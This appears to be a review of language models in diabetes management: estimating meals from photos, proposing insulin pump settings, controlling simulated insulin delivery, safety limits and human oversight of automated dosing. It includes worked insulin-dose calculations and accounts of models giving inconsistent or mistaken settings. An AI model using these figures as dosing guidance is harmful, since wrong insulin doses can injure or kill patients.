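A model that always gives the same answer to the same file could still give different answers about the same dinner, because hardly anyone sends exactly the same photograph twice rather than taking another from a slightly different angle.

Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, measured the two kinds of variation separately. They collected 20 pairs of photographs. Ten pairs showed a meal from two viewpoints, and ten showed it with the dishes rearranged. They sent each photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with settings meant to remove chance, and split the difference between the estimates for photographs A and B as follows:

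average squared difference = (average for A − average for B)² + variance for A + variance for B

Suppose the estimates for one photograph average 60 grams and those for the other average 72, each with a standard deviation of 5 grams. The average squared difference between an estimate for one and an estimate for the other is 144 + 25 + 25, or 194, and its square root is about 14 grams. With perfect repeatability, both 25s would be zero, but the estimates would still differ by 12 grams.

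GPT-5.1's answers varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o, mainly because they changed more when the picture changed. When the picture stayed the same, the two models' answers varied about equally. Rearranging the dishes affected GPT-4o's answers more than a new camera angle did, while both changes strongly affected GPT-5.1's. Energy estimates were the steadiest. Estimates of salt and fibre, which are hard to see in a photograph, varied widely.

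Wang and colleagues did not compare any estimate with the true contents of the meal, so GPT-4o's more consistent estimates may still have been wrong. They suggest combining several photographs as well as several answers, but few people will photograph every meal three times. Two of the three researchers hold shares in a start-up that wants to sell this technology.

A glucose monitor that shows 130 could as easily have shown 132, so the model should give nearly the same advice for both readings.

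### Settings from real pump data

Street later repeated the experiment with glucose and pump records. Diabettech's *The world's first digital endo* tests TuneMyBG, an Android app that costs £4.49 a month. The app packages up to 30 days of a user's data with four fixed prompts, which the user gives to any chatbot. It then displays the chatbot's proposed changes to the settings of a home-built insulin system. Street ran this procedure up to 50 times on each of 11 models, using 14 days of personal data.

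The models read the data well, and at least 96.8% of the figures they quoted were in the file, but their recommendations varied much more. Gemini 3.6 Flash proposed lowering the limit on how much insulin may be active in the body at once in 49 of 50 conversations. It suggested 7 units in 27 of them and anything from 4 to 15 in the others. It also recommended values for a second limit, on the rate of background insulin, which resulted in 18 different pairs of safety limits from the same file. Four other models never proposed changing either limit.

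DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the "fall per unit" setting in 20 of 48 conversations. Street's current value was 56 mg/dL, and the proposals ranged from 30 to 180. For a glucose level 112 mg/dL above target, the current setting gives a correction of 2 units, while the lowest proposal would give 3.7 units and the highest 0.6.

This pattern fits what Fu and colleagues found about tokens. There is only one likely answer when a model copies a figure from a file, but many are plausible when it chooses a new safety limit, and a chat app picks among them partly by chance.

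Gemini 3.6 Flash also made one error in the study so consistently that asking it again would probably have seemed to confirm the wrong answer. The app's package counted only the insulin Street took for meals and corrections, about 20 units a day, and left out about 16 units of background insulin. Gemini treated 20 units as the daily total in 49 of 50 conversations, and in 48 it used that figure to help argue for lower limits. Claude Opus 5 added the missing insulin in all 11 conversations whose answers the app accepted.

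TuneMyBG's check would not have caught any of this. It tests only whether the answer has the right format and copies the current settings correctly, so a "fall per unit" of either 56 or 180 would pass. The user sees one proposal, marked as checked, which makes it harder to give new settings the careful review that DTN-UK asks for.

All these results come from two weeks of one person's data. With a different record, Gemini might give the same limit every time, and the steadier models' answers might vary. But this experiment used the kind of data and decision this report is about, and several of the models were much newer than those in the photograph study.

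### Medical orders that change between runs

An agent has more ways to vary, because it chooses a series of actions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. The agents had to look up patients' data and, where appropriate, record a measurement or order a test, a drug or a referral. Each agent did each task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, making 1,000 runs in all. The team then compared the orders themselves, whereas researchers usually compare only the scores.

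| Model and temperature | Tasks with any order | Orders differed between runs | Order missing from some runs | Different clinical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

Some differences were clerical, such as when an agent sent an order to the wrong address in the record system. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses on a real server, the server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. The simulation had reported success for both, so the agent had no reason to try again.

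Other differences would matter to a patient regardless of the address. In 28 tasks, the Llama agent at the higher temperature recorded a different value, test, drug or dose from one run to the next. Three of those tasks involved the dose.

Much of this variation did not show up in the test's pass-or-fail score. In 22 of the 43 tasks where Llama's orders differed at the higher temperature, the score was the same on all five runs. The agents had nearly always failed all five times, in different ways. No agent passed a task on every run while changing what it ordered. The two models passed only 18% to 31% of their runs.

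The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might not show this inconsistency, and today's leading models are far stronger than either model tested. But a developer can apply the method to any agent by running each task several times and comparing the actions as well as the scores.

### How much variation to allow

Some variation does no harm. Nutrition Insight's *AI diet plans match on quality but differ on water footprint* reports a study in which researchers asked three chatbots for the same diet plans three times each. The quality score changed by an average of 2.4 to 3.1 points out of 45 between runs, more than the 1.6-point gap between the best and worst chatbots. There are many good ways to eat for a week, so a person loses nothing by getting a different plan, as long as both are safe for them. A coach that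 suggests walks also doesn't need to use identical wording each time.

For insulin, the case for identical output is stronger, and the FDA already requires it of UpDoc's dose calculation. If someone's glucose falls dangerously low at night, identical output also lets an engineer rerun the system on the stored readings, reproduce the dose and check whether a software fix prevents that dose. The loss of speed hardly matters when a controller has five minutes between decisions.

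But identical output is a weak guarantee of safety. A controller that always gives 0.4 units of insulin for a reading of 130 mg/dL and 1.4 units for 131 would pass every test of repeatability, but it would be dangerous because ordinary sensor noise would determine which dose the person gets. A more useful requirement would limit how much the dose may change over all the readings the sensor could plausibly have shown. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the conventional formula changes the dose by 0.1 units when the reading changes by 5 mg/dL. A language model's doses could vary a little more than that without much risk.

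Fixed safety limits can enforce such a bound. The program computes the conventional dose and blocks anything more than, say, 0.3 units away from it. A narrower bound lets the model contribute less, but a bound wide enough to let it respond to a cancelled dinner also lets through more of its mistakes. When the input is a photograph of paella, the program has no conventional formula to compare with, so it can only cap the total.

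How much variation is tolerable also depends on how often the system acts. Suppose a controller decides every five minutes, and each dose is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. The errors partly cancel, so after 12 decisions the total is typically off by about 0.17 units. If every dose is instead 0.05 units too high, the excess after an hour is 0.6 units. In a closed loop, a small error that repeats can do more damage than a larger one that varies. An error in a dinner dose can't be averaged out this way, because the person takes that dose only once.

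## Insulin dosing as a test of automatic control

Insulin dosing is a good test of whether a language model can serve as an automatic controller, because mistakes show up in the patient's glucose within hours and conventional controllers already work well enough to provide a comparison. It is also a severe test, because insulin acts slowly, sensor readings lag behind blood glucose, and an overdose can kill.

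*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fast-acting insulin in pumps takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak. After a meal, glucose therefore climbs well before the insulin has much effect. A controller that gave a full correction for every high reading would deliver many doses before the first one peaked, and their combined effect would arrive later. Larger early doses reduce the rise, but the review *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* warns that they also increase the risk of hypoglycaemia.

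Too little insulin is also dangerous. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5 pump, warns users that falsely high sensor readings can lead to too much insulin, seizures and death. Falsely low readings can stop insulin delivery long enough to cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also be fatal.

### How an ordinary controller decides

OpenAPS is a free controller that people with type 1 diabetes developed for themselves, and its rules are simple enough to follow by hand. Every five minutes, it collects the latest glucose reading and the pump's records. It then estimates the insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still working, and forecasts where glucose will end up:

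eventual glucose = current glucose − fall per unit × insulin on board

Suppose someone's glucose is 180 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and 1.5 units are still active. The forecast is 180 − 75, or 105. If the target is 110, the person needs no more insulin. A program that ignored the active insulin would calculate (180 − 110) ÷ 50 and give another 1.4 units. Together, the old and new insulin would lower glucose to about 35, far below the 55 at which Insulet warns of seizures and death without treatment.

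The controller also adjusts for events that nobody has reported. If the active insulin should have lowered glucose by 18 mg/dL in the last 15 minutes but the readings stayed flat, OpenAPS adds about 18 to its forecast, bringing it to 123. That is 13 above the target, which requires 0.26 units of extra insulin. The original version delivers this by raising the pump's background rate by 0.52 units an hour for 30 minutes. It makes this adjustment without identifying the cause, which could be food, stress or a fault in the pump.

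According to OpenAPS, its original version cannot give separate doses because pumps usually limit the size of a dose but not how often a program can order one. A bug that repeated the command could deliver "a potentially lethal quantity of insulin". Repeating a command for a temporary background rate only makes that rate last slightly longer. The controller also limits the rate to the lowest of three figures: the pump's maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. The designers chose these limits so that a person who was awake could always counteract the worst malfunction by eating sugar.

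Commercial controllers use more elaborate forecasts. Omnipod 5 predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin every five minutes. In a trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, a controller that used a forecast kept patients in their target range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for one that mainly reacted to past and present readings.

### An agent that decides every hour

DiabAgent, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a language model to control insulin dosing. At each decision, the model receives the sensor readings, the pump's records and its own notes about the patient. It can wait, order insulin, change the background rate, request a finger-prick test, give the patient fast-acting carbohydrate or replace the infusion set (the tube and the needle or soft plastic tip that carry insulin under the skin). It also writes a reason for its choice and decides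 when to check the patient's data again.

The team built a simulator and used it to create 212 tasks from 32 kinds of situation, including cancelled meals, exercise, illness, leaking pumps and faulty sensors. Each task lasted 72 simulated hours. In the main test, the controllers received no information about meals or other events. The language models made a decision every hour, plus up to six extra a day when an event such as an alarm required one. OpenAPS made a decision every 15 minutes.

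Li and colleagues calculated the scores from the patient's true glucose, which the controllers could not see:

score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × avoidance of lows + 0.15 × steadiness

Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose is between 72 and 144 mg/dL. Avoidance of lows is 100 if glucose never falls below 70, and drops to zero if glucose is below 70 for 15% of the time. Steadiness is 100 when the standard deviation of glucose is 18 mg/dL or less, and zero when it is 108 or more.

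| Controller | Decision interval | Score | Time in range | Avoidance of lows | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiabAgent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
| DiabAgent, GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| DiabAgent, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| DiabAgent, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
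| DiabAgent, GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |
| Standard dose formulas with rules for events | 15 min | 63.6 | 38.4 | 95.0 | 74.2 |
| Standard dose formulas | 15 min | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 | 74.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than OpenAPS, and the other four models scored lower than OpenAPS. All five models beat the standard dose formulas, but those formulas give mealtime insulin only when someone reports a meal, and nobody reported any meals.

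The comparison with OpenAPS depends heavily on the interval between decisions. When Li and colleagues made OpenAPS decide once an hour, its score fell to 63.2, about 10 points below Claude's. It rose to 68.4 with a 30-minute interval and 71.2 with 15 minutes. They did not test the five-minute interval that OpenAPS normally uses. Since each shorter interval helped, OpenAPS might well have matched or overtaken Claude at five minutes. The team also had to approximate two of OpenAPS's calculations. The results include no margin of error, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

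Claude could also do things that OpenAPS's dosing program cannot. The simulator treats a finger-prick test or a snack as an action the agent can take, but a real person would have to wake up and do it. If they slept through the request, Claude would lose some of its advantage.

Still, this is an impressive result for a general-purpose model with no special training in glucose control. It made one decision an hour, without information about meals, and did about as well as a mature controller that made four an hour.

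### What context, notes and a second controller added

Li and colleagues also measured how much context helps by testing Claude Opus 5.5 in two situations. The table shows its scores when it made decisions once an hour.

| Information given to the model | Leaking infusion site | Exercise of varying intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Device data only | 55.2 | 82.1 |
| Device data and meals | 60.1 | 96.3 |
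| Device data, meals and free-text reports | 98.4 | 97.9 |

The free text brought a very large improvement in the leak case but added only 1.6 points in the exercise case. Nearly all the improvement in the exercise case came from the time and carbohydrate content of meals, which conventional controllers can already accept. The leak result may be too favourable. Li and colleagues say the reports can describe upcoming events, but a real person could not report a leak before noticing it.

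More frequent decisions helped less. With only device data, shortening the interval from two hours to 15 minutes raised the scores by 10.5 points for the leak and 3.7 for exercise. Deciding every 15 minutes took about four times as much input text as deciding every hour. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Written notes also seem to help. In six week-long simulations, Claude averaged 71.1 when the researchers erased its notes every night and 74.4 when they kept them. The average rose to 78.7 when the model also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for the next. The patients had no lows in any of these conditions, so the improvement came mainly from more time in range.

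Pairing the agent with a conventional controller may be the most practical design. Li and colleagues tried this in three situations, with the controller adjusting the background insulin rate whenever a new reading arrived.

| Situation | Agent alone | Conventional controller alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping slow meals | 80.6 | 71.8 | 85.2 |
| Stress that comes and goes | 80.2 | 79.1 | 82.8 |
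| Eating again after illness | 74.7 | 67.7 | 74.5 |

The pair scored higher than the conventional controller in all three cases, and higher than the agent alone in two. However, the conventional controller apparently adjusted only the background insulin rate, while the agent could also give doses for suspected meals. Real users of conventional systems normally announce meals and take insulin for them, which should narrow the gap.

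### Lows hidden by a faulty sensor

In case F06, a simulated nine-year-old girl receives insulin for breakfast, misses the meal and then exercises. Her glucose falls, but her sensor reads too high and hides most of the drop.

About ten hours into the run, the sensor read about 94, which is normal. The agent requested a finger-prick test, which showed 50. It gave the girl 12 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate and checked again. The next morning the sensor read about 91, but the agent cited the earlier error in its written reasoning and requested another test, which showed 51. After 15 grams of carbohydrate, her glucose rose to 86 within 15 minutes. On the third morning, the agent cut her background insulin to 20% for two hours before the usual fall began.

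She still had lows, but she spent 3.5% of the time below 70 under the agent (about two and a half hours), compared with 11% under OpenAPS (nearly eight hours). The agent scored 72.8 and OpenAPS scored 48.5.

This is good evidence for the agent because it checked a normal-looking reading with a different kind of measurement, and on later days used what it had learned. Conventional software could also request a finger-prick test after a large breakfast dose and a fall in glucose, but somebody would have to write that rule in advance.

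### A leak that came back

In case E04, a simulated teenage girl has an infusion site that sometimes leaks and a sensor that sometimes reads too high. The agent detected the sensor error with finger-prick tests but was much slower to find the leak. Her glucose barely responded to insulin, and in its written reasons the agent repeatedly blamed unreported food or a change in her insulin needs.

After nearly 13 hours, the agent replaced the infusion set, and the share of insulin reaching her body rose from 15% to 100%. The leak returned about 24 hours into the run and again at 48 hours, but the agent did not replace the set either time. At 50 hours, with the sensor at the top of its range, the agent ordered another 2.5 units, of which she received less than 0.4 units if only 15% got through again.

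Over the three days, the agent ordered 60 doses and replaced the infusion set once. It scored 47.4, while OpenAPS scored 66.2. The parts of the agent's score were 10.65 for time in range, 100 for avoidance of lows and 47 for steadiness:

0.50 × 10.65 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 47 = 5.3 + 35 + 7.1 = 47.4

So 35 of the 47.4 points came from never letting her glucose go low, which is easy when most of the insulin is leaking out. Her glucose was in range for less than eight of the 72 hours and too high for nearly all the rest. Keeping a patient at exactly 300 mg/dL for three days would be poor treatment, but it would score 50, higher than this girl's result, because avoiding lows and staying steady both earn full marks.

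The formula can also give a high score to a run with a dangerous low. Twenty minutes below 70 lowers the avoidance part by about three points and the total by roughly one, and the avoidance penalty is the same whether glucose falls to 65 or 35. Claude's average of 97.3 for avoiding lows corresponds to about 18 minutes below 70 per three-day run. That is short on average, but the patients' safety depends on how those minutes are distributed and how far glucose falls.

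E04 also shows a risk of basing insulin doses on a presumed cause of high glucose. OpenAPS did better without identifying the cause, because it kept adjusting the insulin to the readings. The agent had once identified the right cause but did not test for it again when the same signs returned. Li and colleagues suggest that agents should estimate their uncertainty explicitly and request measurements that can distinguish a change in the patient from a fault in the equipment.

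### A language model trained to copy another controller

In July 2026, Sarkar published LLM-T1D, the controller that explains each dose in words. To build it, Sarkar first trained another controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. The largest penalty was for letting glucose fall to 39 mg/dL or below. Sarkar then turned that controller's decisions into text and trained two small open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to reproduce them.

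Between the language model and the pump, an override layer applies two fixed limits:

- If a dose would take the insulin on board above the patient's limit, the code reduces it.
- If glucose is close to a low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 a minute, the code blocks everything except background insulin.

A separate check compares the dose with the model's explanation. If the model orders a large dose but describes glucose as falling rapidly, the system discards the order, returns to a preset background rate of insulin and alerts a person.

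Sarkar tested the controllers on ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents, with 100 randomised days for each. The patients ate 180 grams of carbohydrate a day, and the controllers received no meal announcements. The conventional treatment used for comparison did receive them, with realistic errors in the carbohydrate counts. A catastrophic failure means glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600.

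| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: catastrophic failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional treatment, meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement-learning controller | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

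(The 73.5% for Llama is unrelated to Claude's score of 73.5 in DiabAgent. It is the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a much wider range.)

Llama kept adults' blood glucose in range slightly longer than conventional treatment did, and they didn't have to count carbohydrates. But it had more than four times as many catastrophic failures, and in adolescents it did worse on both measures. Because the device can kill, failures should carry more weight than time in range. Sarkar stresses that the language models failed less often than the controller they were copying, which is true but a weak test of safety.

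Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smoothed out the original controller's more extreme decisions. The override layer could be a simpler explanation, because Sarkar does not describe running the original controller with the same layer. Sarkar also does not report how often the layer changed a dose, so readers cannot tell how much of the safety came from the model and how much from the layer. In a note with the results, Sarkar describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", which leaves their exact origin unclear.

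One of the sample explanations shows a weakness in checking words against doses. The patient's glucose is 165 and labelled "falling", with earlier readings listed as 150, 130 and 200. In another example, glucose is 195 and "rising", with earlier readings of 180, 165 and 150, which makes most sense if the newest is listed first. In that order, the first patient's glucose had been rising, from 130 to 150 to 165. The model still described it as falling fast and gave no insulin, and its explanation was rated "outstanding" in the human evaluation. The check would also pass the explanation, because it agrees with the dose.

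### What fixed safety limits stop and miss

Fixed limits are very good at stopping a dose that would be wrong in almost any circumstances, but much less useful against an ordinary dose given for the wrong reason.

| Error | Effect of fixed limits |
|---|---|
| The model orders 14 units instead of 1.4 | A limit on each dose blocks or reduces it |
| It orders a unit every five minutes | A limit on insulin on board stops it after a few doses |
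| It orders insulin while the sensor shows a rapid fall towards a low | A lockout blocks it |
| It gives insulin because the sensor reads 180 when the true value is 130 | The limits can slow it, but usually not prevent it |
| It keeps ordering insulin through a leaking infusion site | They may allow nearly all of it |
| It gives too little insulin for two days | A maximum dose has no effect |

According to its documentation, AAPS, an open-source Android app for automatic insulin delivery, limits each automatic dose to the smallest of three amounts: the background insulin for a set time, such as 30 minutes; half the insulin the patient currently needs; and what remains of the allowance for insulin still active in the body.

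In the earlier example, a false reading of 180 raised the calculated dose from 0.4 units to 1.4. If the person's background rate is 0.9 units an hour, 30 minutes' worth is 0.45 units. Half of the calculated dose is 0.7 units, and the person has plenty of their allowance left. The program therefore gives 0.45 units, very close to the correct 0.4. If the next reading is correct, the error has done hardly any harm.

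If the false reading continues, the program calculates that the person still needs 0.95 units and gives another 0.45. Five minutes later, it gives half of the remaining 0.5, bringing the total to 1.15 of the 1.4 units in ten minutes. The limits give the sensor a little time to recover, but they cannot correct an error that lasts.

In the E04 case, the simulated pump rejected just one of the agent's 60 doses, because it came too soon after the previous one. The other 59 were acceptable individually. A limit on insulin on board could even have made matters worse, since the program would have counted insulin that had leaked onto the skin as active. A more useful rule would require a new infusion set after several corrections in a row fail to lower glucose.

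Limiting how far the agent can depart from the conventional dose can prevent both overdoses and undertreatment. But in F06, the conventional controller was relying on a false reading, and the agent was right to cut the girl's insulin to 20%. A narrow limit in both directions would have prevented that cut. Designers could allow large reductions but only small increases, because high glucose usually leaves more time to react than a severe low. They would then need an alarm for insulin that stays too low for hours.

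A program can also predict the effect of an action before allowing it. *From Prediction to Intervention* (Huang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for food. A language model proposes changes to a meal, fixed rules reject unsuitable ones, and a separate model predicts how the rest would affect glucose. For insulin, though, a predictor that received the same false reading as the language model would probably approve the wrong dose. A fixed dosing algorithm like UpDoc's has the same weakness.

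### Delays and lost connections

The strongest language models run on their suppliers' servers, so a pump that depended on one would need a working phone, an internet connection and a server that was not overloaded. Conventional controllers can run on the pump itself. Insulet's Omnipod 5 works this way, and it continues adjusting insulin when the phone is out of range.

When the agent decides only once an hour, a slow answer is usually harmless, but acting on an outdated one can be dangerous. Suppose the model recommends 1.4 units and the phone loses its signal before the order reaches the pump. The person gives themselves 1.4 units manually. When the signal returns 25 minutes later, the original order arrives and the pump delivers another 1.4 units, doubling the dose. The DiabAgent results do not include response times, so they don't show how often an answer would arrive late.

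Developers can put an expiry time on every order and recheck the patient's condition just before delivery. The later version of OpenAPS, which can give small automatic doses, does something similar. It checks the amount of insulin left in the pump, reads the full treatment history and calculates a dose. Just before delivering that dose, it checks the remaining insulin again and confirms whether the pump is already giving a dose. If anyone has used the pump to give insulin in the meantime, the two insulin readings will not match.

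Temporary background rates make a lost connection fairly safe because they expire. In the earlier example, OpenAPS raised the rate for 30 minutes to deliver an extra 0.26 units. If the controller fails during that time, the pump returns to its usual rate when the 30 minutes end, and the person has received at most that extra amount. Before each small automatic dose, OpenAPS also sets the background rate to zero for long enough to compensate if the expected food never arrives. The pump follows this setting even if the connection drops after the dose.

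When sensor readings stop, even a controller on the pump has nothing recent to act on. According to an older Omnipod guide, after 20 minutes without readings the app displays "Limited" and the system can no longer fully adjust the insulin. OpenAPS returns to the patient's programmed background rate when data are missing or contradictory.

US rules already require this kind of planning. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires makers of these controllers to show that treatment remains safe when a connection is interrupted, lost or restored. The controller must also work safely when it receives data outside specified bounds and keep a record of its commands. A language model that controlled a pump would probably have to meet the same requirements.

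A conventional controller is the natural fallback when the model is unavailable. Sarkar proposes that a smaller model set the doses, that explanations be produced separately on a phone, and that a simple controller take over if the model fails or its output is uncertain. The controller needs a record of every dose the model has given, or it will fail to account for insulin still active in the body and give too much.

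It also matters which controller has priority. When Li and colleagues paired their agent with a conventional program, any temporary insulin rate the agent set overrode the program until the rate expired or the agent cancelled it. The program could therefore improve control between the agent's decisions, but it could not correct a bad rate while that rate was running. To use the program as a safeguard, a designer would have to let it cut the insulin at any time.

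Software can detect a lost connection much more easily than a mistaken explanation. In E04, the agent responded throughout and gave plausible reasons for its doses, so a fallback designed to start only when the model stopped responding would never have taken over.

### What simulated patients leave out

Neither of these language-model controllers gave insulin to a real patient. Simulation is the right place to begin, because researchers can test two controllers on the same patient with the same faults, and nobody gets hurt. In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator used in Sarkar's study as a substitute for animal tests of some insulin treatments, but not for trials in people. The FDA's rules for automatic insulin controllers require clinical data.

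Simulated patients differ from each other only in the ways programmers have included. Sarkar argues that thousands of simulated days provide more statistical power than a small human trial, but 2,000 days from 20 virtual patients still cover only 20 patients. Grams of carbohydrate alone also don't fully describe a real meal. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues note that fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise in glucose, and that doctors still do not know exactly how much extra insulin to give or when.

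A controller can also fit its simulator too closely. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies simulated diabetes treatment, warns that a controller can meet its safety limits on average during training and still violate them with patients whose bodies respond differently. This concern applies most directly to LLM-T1D, which learned from a controller trained in simulation. DiabAgent's models were not trained on the simulated patients, but the same team designed the simulator, the tasks and the agent, so the tasks may favour the kinds of problem the agent was built to handle.

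Li and colleagues accept that their simulator differs from real bodies, which limits what they can conclude about patients. They plan to simulate individual people using their sensor and pump records, then check the simulations against records not used to build them. Sarkar proposes to replay real data, run the controller without letting it deliver insulin, and then test it on people under supervision.

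Other kinds of learned controller have already reached human trials. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a small study in which patients used a neural network and a conventional forecasting controller at different times. Patients' glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the conventional controller, and it was below 70 mg/dL for almost the same amount of time with each. The network was not a language model and did not use free text. Its main advantage was that it needed only one-sixth as much computation as the conventional controller. A large language model would need far more than either.

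## Do people catch the model's mistakes?

Gary Marcus and other critics want a person to approve what a language model does with sensor data. This approval makes a system safer only if the person notices when the model is wrong. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Researchers have measured this bias in doctors who read ECGs with a computer's help and, more recently, in doctors who use ChatGPT. There is much less evidence about patients.

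### Approving, watching and reviewing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts human oversight into three arrangements. A person can approve each decision, watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong, or set its goals and review the results afterwards. If a language model controlled an insulin pump, the person's task would differ under each arrangement.

| The person's job | What they must see | What they must know | Time they have |
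|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each dose | The proposed dose, recent glucose readings and the insulin still active | How to work out a dose themselves | As long as they like, but the dose waits |
| Watch and intervene | The pump's actions as they happen, and an alarm that sounds early enough | What normal control looks like and how to take over | Minutes |
| Review afterwards | A record of every reading, dose and change | How to tell a pattern from chance | Days, but any harm has already happened |

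The record for a later review has to include the system's actions as well as its predictions. A parent could not tell from a log of glucose forecasts that an agent had cancelled the background insulin at two in the morning.

Approving each dose gives a person the most control, but it does not suit a controller that decides every five minutes. Suppose the person needs 30 seconds to pick up the phone, look at the glucose graph, think about the insulin already at work and tap a button. Then

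288 decisions × 30 seconds = 8,640 seconds, or 2 hours 24 minutes a day

Ninety-six of those decisions fall within eight hours of sleep, so the phone would ring every five minutes until morning. If the person slept through it, the pump could withhold the dose, which would end automatic control for the night, or deliver it without approval, which would defeat the purpose of asking. Even an agent that decides once an hour, as DiabAgent did in its main test, would wake the person eight times.

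The person would also get very little practice at finding errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a bad one comes up about every three and a half days, and by then tapping "approve" is probably a habit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

### Doctors with a wrong diagnosis in front of them

ECG machines have printed automatic diagnoses for decades, and doctors are responsible for checking them. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested how well doctors do this. Fifteen junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties read the same 100 ECGs in three rounds, four weeks apart. In one round they had no help. In another, each ECG came with a single diagnosis, which the doctors could confirm or replace with their own. The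 researchers had deliberately made half of these diagnoses wrong.

The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong diagnoses and the others accepted 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct ones. The doctors had the full trace and no time limit, which should have made mistakes easier to catch, but they knew nothing about the patients' symptoms or history. Asking the doctors how sure they were would not have helped much in spotting wrong readings, because confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. The cardiology trainees stayed more confident than the others even when their readings were dangerously wrong.

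A wrong computer label can also affect treatment without changing how a doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 trainee doctors received a short case description and the same ECG. Some copies carried a false label of acute ischaemia, meaning that part of the heart muscle was short of blood. The label made no significant difference to the doctors' own interpretations of the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who did not. A hospital that checked only whether its doctors read ECGs correctly would have missed this effect. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

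Doctors also miss errors in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region. ECG software had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms in each patient, and it was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The doctors' review still cut the share of false diagnoses from 9% to under 4%.

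How often doctors change a report is harder to interpret. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors at a Los Angeles medical centre had changed 31.3% of 159,630 automatic ECG reports. When the software reported an "anterior infarct" (damage to the front of the heart), they deleted the term 44.6% of the time, so they were not just approving whatever the software reported. But an edit may only change the wording, and an unedited report may contain an error that the doctor missed. The share of edited reports fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023. Better software probably explains much of that fall, but the share would also fall if doctors checked reports less closely.

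### Faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases.

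The doctors with unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

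The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than with none. The model, GPT-4o, is old by now, but that matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors and measured how the doctors responded to them.

People may find a machine especially persuasive when it has been right so far. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Someone whose app has estimated their meals well for a month is in much the same position as those radiologists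 after the ten correct suggestions.

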